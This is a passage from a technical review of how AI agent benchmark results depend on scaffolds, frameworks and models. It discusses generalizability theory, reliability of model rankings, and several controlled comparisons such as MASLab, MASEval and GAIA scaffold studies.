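The intervals described so far account for variation across runs and tasks, but they keep the scaffold and the model fixed. A claim that one model is better than another should also hold in other scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues, whose limit on reliability was covered under common scaffolds, use generalizability theory to account for variation between scaffolds. Psychologists developed the theory to study how much a test score depends on the particular questions and examiners. It separates the variation in scores by source, then calculates how reliable a ranking would be with more tasks or scaffolds, for example.

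Hardy and colleagues model the log-odds of success, log(p / (1 − p)), as a sum of effects. There is one effect for each task, model and scaffold, and one for each pairing of these, since a model may be unusually good at a certain task or in a certain scaffold. With *t* tasks and *n* scaffolds, the reliability of a ranking of models is

σ²(M) / [σ²(M) + σ²(MT)/t + σ²(MA)/n + σ²(R)/(t × n)]

The terms σ²(M) and σ²(MA) are the same as in the earlier limit, and σ²(MT) is the variance from some models being better suited to particular tasks. The residual variance σ²(R) covers everything else, including chance variation in a single run, and is fixed at π²/3, or about 3.29, in the statistical model. There is no term for task difficulty, because a hard task lowers every model's score without changing their order.

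Suppose σ²(M) is 1, σ²(MT) is 0.5 and σ²(MA) is 0.8. With 50 tasks and one scaffold, the reliability is

1 / (1 + 0.01 + 0.8 + 0.066) = 0.53

Other designs compare as follows:

| Tasks | Scaffolds | Rollouts per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.53 |
| 150 | 1 | 150 | 0.55 |
| Unlimited | 1 | Unlimited | 0.56 |
| 17 | 3 | 51 | 0.73 |
| 50 | 3 | 150 | 0.77 |

Running seventeen tasks in three scaffolds ranks models much more reliably than running any number of tasks in one scaffold. Reliability is the squared correlation between the measured scores and the models' lasting differences. If both are normally distributed, two randomly chosen models will be in the right order about 76% of the time at a reliability of 0.53 and 84% at 0.77, compared with 50% by chance.

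The study covers 22 benchmarks, nine from HAL and 13 from a collection called Harbor Index. Its results for individual benchmarks come only from the nine in HAL, which include 29,923 rollouts, 54 models and 13 scaffolds. Harbor Index has too few tasks per benchmark to give separate results for each, so the study uses it only to check the pooled analysis.

Rankings of fixed systems were much more reliable (0.935 to 0.994) than rankings of the underlying models (0.148 to 0.841). By the same conversion, a reliability of 0.148 means that a random pair of models is in the right order about 63% of the time. Unlimited extra tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most 0.097 on any of the nine benchmarks. Only CORE-Bench Hard and SciCode could exceed 0.75 by adding tasks alone.

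Spreading tasks over several benchmarks helped more when the aim was to rank models on agent tasks in general. With the same number of tasks, projected reliability rose from about 0.44 with one benchmark to 0.75 with nine. Hardy and colleagues estimate that 14 tasks from each benchmark would give a reliability of about 0.71 for $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set.

The pooled ranking agreed with four outside benchmarks better than HAL's plain average scores did, with a mean rank correlation of 0.79 versus 0.46. However, three of the four comparisons involved only six or seven models, and none of the four improvements was statistically clear by itself.

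### How far to trust the reliability figures

The formula treats the tasks and scaffolds as random draws from a larger population. Scaffolds fit this assumption poorly because developers often build them for one benchmark. HAL usually compares a general-purpose scaffold with a specialised one, and two general-purpose scaffolds might produce more similar model rankings. The analysis also assumes that the effects are independent and normally distributed. It measures reliability in log-odds, while leaderboards rank models by percentages, so the figures apply only approximately to published rankings.

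Reliability also depends on which models are compared. If they are all close in ability, σ²(M) is small and even an excellent benchmark will have low reliability. Adding a few very weak models would raise reliability without making the best ones easier to tell apart.

The main weakness is that each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds. On some benchmarks, few models ran in more than one scaffold. USACO, a set of programming-contest problems, has 13 models but only 14 combinations of model and scaffold, so just one model ran in both scaffolds. On the small version of SWE-bench Verified, two of 24 models did. In such cases the data provide very little information about σ²(MA), and the estimate depends heavily on the researchers' prior assumptions.

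The uncertainty is large even where more models overlap. On Online-Mind2Web, the study measured the agreement between two scaffolds' rankings of the models at 0.151, with a 95% interval of 0.004 to 0.577. Pooling the benchmarks helps only partly, since 11 of the 13 scaffolds appear on just one benchmark. The τ-bench data also include a few-shot scaffold, apparently the one whose results Kapoor and colleagues discarded because its examples contained test tasks. If the leaked examples helped some models more than others, the effect would look like a real difference in how well models suit the scaffold.

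The general conclusion that extra tasks cannot make up for too few scaffolds is more reliable than the individual figures. HAL's data can show that a model's advantage in one scaffold is often substantial, but not exactly how large it is on each benchmark.

### Ranking methods instead of models

For a comparison of agent methods, the roles are reversed. The method is now the thing to rank, and the model is a condition that the ranking should hold across. The same formula applies once methods and models change places. Keep the invented variances from before, and add a variance of 0.4 between methods and 1 for methods that suit particular tasks. One set of results on 50 tasks then supports three claims to very different degrees:

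| Claim | Tested with | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| This combination of model and method is better | 50 tasks | 0.96 |
| This model is better | 50 tasks, one method | 0.53 |
| This method is better | 50 tasks, one model | 0.31 |

Testing the methods on 150 tasks instead of 50 raises the last figure only to 0.33. Using the same extra rollouts to test them on two more models raises it to 0.56. In MASLab's comparison, whether EvoMAC or MapCoder won depended on the model, which a one-model test cannot reveal. A narrow confidence interval from such a test is still valid, but only for the two methods on that model.

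## What controlled comparisons have found

In MASLab's main experiment, Ye, Huang and colleagues tested twelve general methods, including two single-call baselines, on ten benchmarks in mathematics, science, general knowledge, medicine and coding. They ran every method on both Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B, with the same inputs, token limit and scoring, which makes it possible to compare how the methods rank on each model.

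### Multi-agent methods and a single call

These are the average scores of eight of the twelve:

| Method | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen-2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Single call | 58.9% | 62.1% |
| Single call, prompted to reason step by step | 61.1% | 62.6% |
| Self-consistency | 61.6% | 63.8% |
| Debate | 62.4% | 63.6% |
| MAS-GPT | 63.6% | 63.4% |
| DyLAN | 62.0% | 61.5% |
| AgentVerse | 61.2% | 61.2% |
| AutoGen | 53.8% | 57.6% |

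No method scored best in every domain. With Llama, AFlow-Math led on MATH, DyLAN on GPQA's science questions, debate on general knowledge and medicine, and AgentVerse on both coding benchmarks. With Qwen, a single model call with step-by-step reasoning scored best on the coding test HumanEval.

MAS-GPT, a model that writes a multi-agent program for each question, had the highest average with Llama, 4.7 points above a plain single call. With Qwen, self-consistency came first, although its agents never communicate, and it beat the single call by only 1.7 points. Prompting the single call to reason step by step reduced these leads to 2.5 and 1.2 points. Rui Ye, one of the comparison's organisers, is also the first author of the MAS-GPT paper.

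Ye and colleagues give no error bars for accuracy. By Wang's rule of thumb from the previous section, the standard error of a difference between two of these averages is roughly one point. Most of that error comes from AIME, which has only 30 contest problems but makes up a tenth of the average. The 4.7-point lead is well outside this error, but the 1.7-point lead is not. The smaller lead also belongs to the best of eleven alternatives, and the best of eleven would probably lead by about a point by chance even if none were better than a single call.

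Ye and colleagues suggest that MAS-GPT's lead shrank with Qwen because Llama is better at collaborating. A simpler explanation is that Qwen left less room for improvement. More than half of the lead with Llama came from AIME and GSM-Hard, and on GSM-Hard a single call to Qwen already scored 63.2%, compared with 52.8% for Llama.

Two experiments in MAFBench tested common components of multi-agent methods separately. In one, Orogat and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write machine-learning programs for five datasets. Calling the agent a data scientist, a researcher or an engineer barely changed the results. Detailed instructions from an expert raised the F1 score on a set of Yelp reviews from about 42 to between 96 and 100. Scores that high are surprising for predicting star ratings, and the programs may have used a column that reveals the rating.

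The other experiment varied which agents could exchange messages. When all the agents had to agree on one value, only a fully connected network succeeded consistently, and it needed three rounds even with 100 agents. When 50 agents had to form pairs, the same network had a success rate of 0.24, compared with 0.80 for a hierarchy. A multi-agent method can therefore fail because its communication pattern doesn't suit the task. Each configuration ran only once, so smaller differences between networks are less certain.

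### Frameworks and models

Emde and colleagues used MASEval to test whether the framework matters as much as the model. They built the same agent designs in smolagents, LangGraph and LlamaIndex, and ran each on three mid-priced models: Gemini 3.0 Flash, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each framework kept its own system prompts, error handling and way of presenting tools. They tested 27 combinations of framework, model and benchmark, covering two domains per benchmark.

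The table gives the gap between the best and worst model within a framework, averaged over the frameworks, and the gap between the best and worst framework for a model, averaged over the models.

| Benchmark and domain | Measure | Range between models | Range between frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACS, travel | Goals achieved | 23.6 | 17.7 |
| MACS, mortgages | Goals achieved | 13.7 | 8.7 |
| ConVerse, travel planning | Attacks resisted | 16.8 | 20.1 |
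| ConVerse, real estate | Attacks resisted | 17.6 | 16.0 |
| MultiAgentBench, research | Tasks completed | 3.8 | 5.6 |
| MultiAgentBench, bargaining | Task score | 9.6 | 6.4 |
| Average | | 14.2 | 12.4 |

Emde and colleagues conclude that the two choices matter about equally for models of similar ability. However, chance alone produces a range of scores even when there is no real difference. If each score had a standard error of four points, the range across three equally good frameworks would average almost seven points. The models ran at a temperature of 1.0, and the paper gives no error bars. Noise inflates both ranges by similar amounts, which makes them look more alike than they are.

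Averaging over all the domains removes some of this noise. The frameworks then score 87.9 (smolagents), 85.3 (LlamaIndex) and 82.4 (LangGraph), and the models score 87.3 (Haiku), 86.4 (Gemini) and 81.9 (GPT-5-mini). Both sets span about 5.4 points, which supports the claim for these three frameworks and three models. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that more expensive or much weaker models would probably widen the gap between models.

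The much larger ranges within single domains come partly from chance and partly from how well particular models and frameworks work together. Haiku achieved 90.4% of its goals on the MACS travel tasks with smolagents and 59.5% with LlamaIndex. In ConVerse's travel domain, Gemini resisted 93.8% of attacks with LlamaIndex and 60.0% with LangGraph, while Haiku did slightly better with LangGraph. A framework with a good average score could therefore easily be a poor choice for a particular model. Gemini played the attackers and judged the results, which may have affected its scores.

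Frameworks can also differ in speed. Orogat and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini "What is 2+2?" 50 times through each framework and measured how much of the time passed outside the model call.

| Route to the model | Median time | Time outside the model call |
|---|---|---|
| Direct call | 495 ms | – |
| Minimal environment-based design | 522 ms | 14 ms |
| LangGraph | 548 ms | 2 ms |
| CrewAI | 741 ms | 17 ms |
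| Agno | 902 ms | 365 ms |
| OpenAI's agent SDK | 1,275 ms | 21 ms |
| Concordia | 30,564 ms | 28,643 ms |

Concordia took about 60 times as long as a direct model call. Orogat and colleagues' minimal version of the same type of design added only milliseconds, so the delay comes from Concordia's implementation. Model calls took up less than a tenth of the time, so Concordia's loops and the work of saving its state are likelier causes than its use of a model to interpret actions, which Orogat and colleagues partly blame.

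OpenAI's SDK took more than twice as long as a direct call, but its own code accounted for only 21 ms. The rest was spent waiting for the model, so anyone comparing only total times would have wrongly attributed the slowdown to the SDK.

### When a model cannot follow the scaffold's rules

CrewAI can ask the model for a plan in a fixed format, then add the plan to the task. Orogat and colleagues compared this with free-text plans and with no plan, on ten models. A selection:

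| Model | Benchmark | No plan | CrewAI's format | Free-text plan | Outputs that broke CrewAI's format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | CommonsenseQA | 69.9% | 37.6% | 74.0% | 41% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 100 MATH problems | 80.0% | 48.0% | 76.0% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100 MATH problems | 86.0% | 60.0% | 84.0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | GSM8K | 94.2% | 80.7% | 78.2% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 100 MATH problems | 94.0% | 93.0% | 94.0% | 0% |
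| Claude Opus 5 | 100 MATH problems | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 0% |

The format lowered Qwen-7B's score by 32 points, and unreadable output explains nearly all of the drop. If 41% of its answers failed because they were unreadable and the rest were as accurate as before, its score would fall to about 41%.

Orogat and colleagues attribute most of the losses in weaker models to formatting, but GPT-4.1 lost 26 points on the MATH problems and 13.5 on GSM8K without breaking the format once. On GSM8K it lost even more with a free-text plan, so the plan itself seems to have lowered its score.

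Most configurations were run only once. In five repeated runs with four models on the MATH problems, scores varied by at most 4.1 points, so chance is unlikely to explain losses of 26 or 32 points. Differences of a few points on only 100 problems are weak evidence of a real difference.

A scaffold's rules can make a model waste tokens even when it succeeds at the task. smolagents requires a tool call at every step, which led GPT-5-mini to keep sending clarification questions to the simulated user on MACS. After reaching the limit of five questions, it misread the error message and repeated the same call up to 23 times. Emde and colleagues found that it often used at least ten times as many tokens as other models. Its score did not always suffer. On the mortgage tasks, it achieved 85.8% of its goals with smolagents, more than with either of the other frameworks.

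Very small models may stop before they have finished a task. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Mingbird*, compared their scaffold with three others on models that can run on a personal computer. A Gemma model with 2 billion parameters scored 0.821 in their scaffold and 0.271 in the best of the others. In 53 of its 54 runs in the other scaffolds, the model stopped within two minutes, although it had at least 90 minutes. Wang and Huang designed their scaffold for small models on Windows, while the others target large cloud models and Unix-like systems, so the gap partly reflects the choice of test.

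The ablation of Mingbird is better evidence that the scaffold's checks help. The scaffold tests whether the required files exist and work before it accepts a claim that the task is finished. Switching off five of its six completion controls lowered the score by 0.152 (95% interval 0.064 to 0.246) on 18 new tasks with three repeats.

### Three scaffolds on GAIA

For *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) registered hypotheses before collecting data, then used Inspect to run five models in three scaffolds on 139 GAIA questions, with three attempts at each question. In the ReAct scaffold, one agent alternates between reasoning and using tools. The multi-agent scaffold has a planner, an actor that uses the tools and a rater that decides whether the answer is good enough. In the planner-executor scaffold, the model first writes a plan without tools, then carries it out from a fresh prompt.

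These are the results on the 86 harder questions, known as Level 2, with attempts that ended in an error counted as failures:

| Model | ReAct | Multi-agent | Planner-executor | Multi-agent minus planner-executor (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 42.6% | 22.5% | +20.2 (11.6 to 28.7) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 62.0% | 59.7% | +2.3 (−4.7 to 9.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 69.8% | 65.5% | +4.3 (−1.6 to 10.5) |
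| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | −10.9 (−18.6 to −3.5) |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | −4.3 (−8.9 to 0.8) |

The paper's headline figure is a gap of 28 points between scaffolds for Opus, but the table shows 14. The difference comes from a software defect. During the study, Anthropic's servers began returning an error code that Anthropic's Python library could not read. When the harness sent the faulty result back with its next request, the server rejected it and the attempt ended. A patch let the library read the code, but the underlying error kept ending attempts. The defect affected 314 attempts in all.

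For Opus at Level 2, it ended 43 of the 258 multi-agent attempts and none of the ReAct attempts. If those 43 count as failures, the multi-agent scaffold scores 69.8% and leads ReAct by 14 percentage points. Excluding them raises its score to 83.7% and its lead to 28 points.

Neither figure measures what would have happened without the defect. The lead would have been 22 points if half of the lost attempts had succeeded, and 31 points if all of them had. Starace treats 28 as the corrected figure, which assumes that the lost attempts would have succeeded as often as the others. They would probably have succeeded less often, because the error arose after Inspect had shortened a long history, and harder questions tend to produce longer histories.

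A third analysis includes only the 80 questions on which every combination of model and scaffold completed at least one attempt. It also gives a lead of about 14 points, but it still counts the lost attempts as failures, so it does not independently support the lower figure. Settling the matter would require rerunning the 43 attempts.

The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had Inspect's web browser, while the other two had a web search tool and a text editor. Any comparison with ReAct therefore measures the combined effect of the tools and the arrangement of agents. The defect involved Anthropic's web-fetching tool, which is presumably why it did not affect ReAct.

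The last column of the table avoids this problem because both scaffolds had the same tools. The multi-agent scaffold did clearly better with Haiku and clearly worse with Gemini, and there was no clear difference with the other three models. The defect affected both scaffolds, so it distorts this comparison less than the one with ReAct.

Starace reports that the multi-agent scaffold clearly beat ReAct at Level 2 only for Anthropic's models, and Sonnet's advantage is clear only if the lost attempts are left out. Another possible explanation is the different tools. The search tool used each provider's own search service where one was available, so Anthropic's models may have gained from Anthropic's search, whatever the number of agents. Opus's scores are consistent with this explanation, since without the lost attempts it scored 82.4% with the planner-executor scaffold, almost as much as with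 the multi-agent one. Haiku's scores are evidence against it, because Haiku scored lower with the planner-executor scaffold than with ReAct.

All the models ran with reasoning switched off to save money. A separate planner may add less when the model already plans in its own reasoning, so the results may not apply to normal use.

### Studies that found small or stable effects

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) also registered his main experiment in advance. He ran six models on four safety benchmarks, which cover social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Two of his three scaffolds, ReAct and a multi-agent scaffold, each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points compared with direct prompting, which was within the two-point margin he had set in advance for treating conditions as equivalent.

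The third scaffold, map-reduce, splits each question among several workers and combines their answers. It lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 percentage points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1). Splitting the question usually removed the multiple-choice options, so the workers answered an open-ended question and the scaffold had to match their answers to the options. In a separate experiment, changing only the format moved scores by about 5 to 20 points on three of the four benchmarks. The drop under map-reduce may therefore be due more to the change in format than to less safe behaviour.

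Gringras also calculates that the scaffold explains 0.5% of the variation in outcomes and the benchmark 15.1%. A scaffold can change the share of safe answers by several percentage points and still explain only 0.5% of the variation, because each answer is either safe or unsafe and answers vary a great deal whatever the scaffold. For example, if about 70% of answers are safe and one of four equally common conditions lowers that share by 7.3 points, the drop accounts for about 0.5% of the variance.

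Averages over models can hide large effects too. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Gringras therefore recommends testing each configuration separately, even though most of the average effects he found are small.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) examines whether a smaller set of tasks can predict how agents rank on the full benchmark. Across the eight benchmarks and 33 scaffolds it covers, rankings seem more stable than scores. The paper's method keeps only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved, which removes 44% to 70% of the tasks.

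When the agents came from a scaffold that had not been used to choose the tasks, the best selection method still ranked about 90% of agent pairs correctly. Predictions of the actual scores were much less accurate, explaining 65% of the variation, down from 90%.

This result is useful for saving money, but it does not show that models keep their order when the scaffold changes. If model A beats model B in one scaffold and loses to it in another, a good subset of tasks would predict both results, and the agreement would be perfect even though the models' order had reversed. Some of the agreement is also automatic, because the full score being predicted includes the selected tasks.

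Ndzomga's findings are compatible with the reversals in UniACE and with Hardy and colleagues' finding that rankings of complete systems are far more reliable than rankings of models.

### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. Gringras's questions need only one reply, so a scaffold has few chances to help unless it changes the question. GAIA requires searching, reading files and running code, and a scaffold can affect every step. In MASLab's GAIA test, ReAct with tools scored 91% higher than a single call with GPT-4.1-mini and 171% higher with GPT-4.1. Tools made a far larger difference on GAIA than any multi-agent method made on the ten benchmarks that did not need tools.

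The conclusion of a comparison also depends on which outcome it measures. Vats and Golev's scaffolds solved similar numbers of tasks but used very different numbers of tokens in the same runs.

Weak models are often more sensitive to the scaffold because they break formats or stop early. Starace predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive, but rejected this because Opus had the largest gap between scaffolds. However, that gap depends on the comparison with ReAct, which had different tools. Haiku, the weakest model, had the largest difference between the two scaffolds with the same tools. Gemini's clear difference between scaffolds still shows that a strong model can be sensitive.

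Small samples also make it hard to separate scaffold effects from variation between runs. In the 15-task retail test from *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by four tasks, while rerunning Claude Sonnet 4.6 with no changes moved its score by two. ReAct scored lowest with all three models, which is slightly better evidence of a real effect than any single gap in scores.

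### Results on models from late 2026

The newest models seem to avoid some of these problems. GPT-5.6-Terra, GPT-5.6-Luna and Claude Opus 5 never broke CrewAI's planning format, and using it lowered their accuracy by less than three points on every benchmark. But Opus 5 took 9 to 15 times as long with CrewAI's plans as without a plan.

General-purpose scaffolds still differ in performance. Zhang and colleagues found that EvoX scored about three points above the average of its five rivals, and that it stayed ahead when they removed any one of the six models. Nearly all of the lead came from GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, and removing both would leave EvoX roughly level with the average.

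*Finding the Right Fit* (2026) covers 66 combinations of model and scaffold on three benchmarks. The ranking of models, the best scaffold for each model, and the success of scaffolds paired with their own developers' models all depended on the task. A few combinations, such as the openJiuwen scaffold with Kimi, stayed ahead on all three benchmarks. The results include only one run per task, and budgets and settings did not always match, so some of the differences between tasks may be due to chance or unequal conditions.

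*When Agents Fail* (2026) also reports that model rankings change between scaffolds, and recommends running every model in every scaffold on the same tasks. The same design would suit multi-agent methods. MASLab's main results come from two models released in 2024. Running its methods repeatedly on several current models would show whether their small leads over a single call remain.
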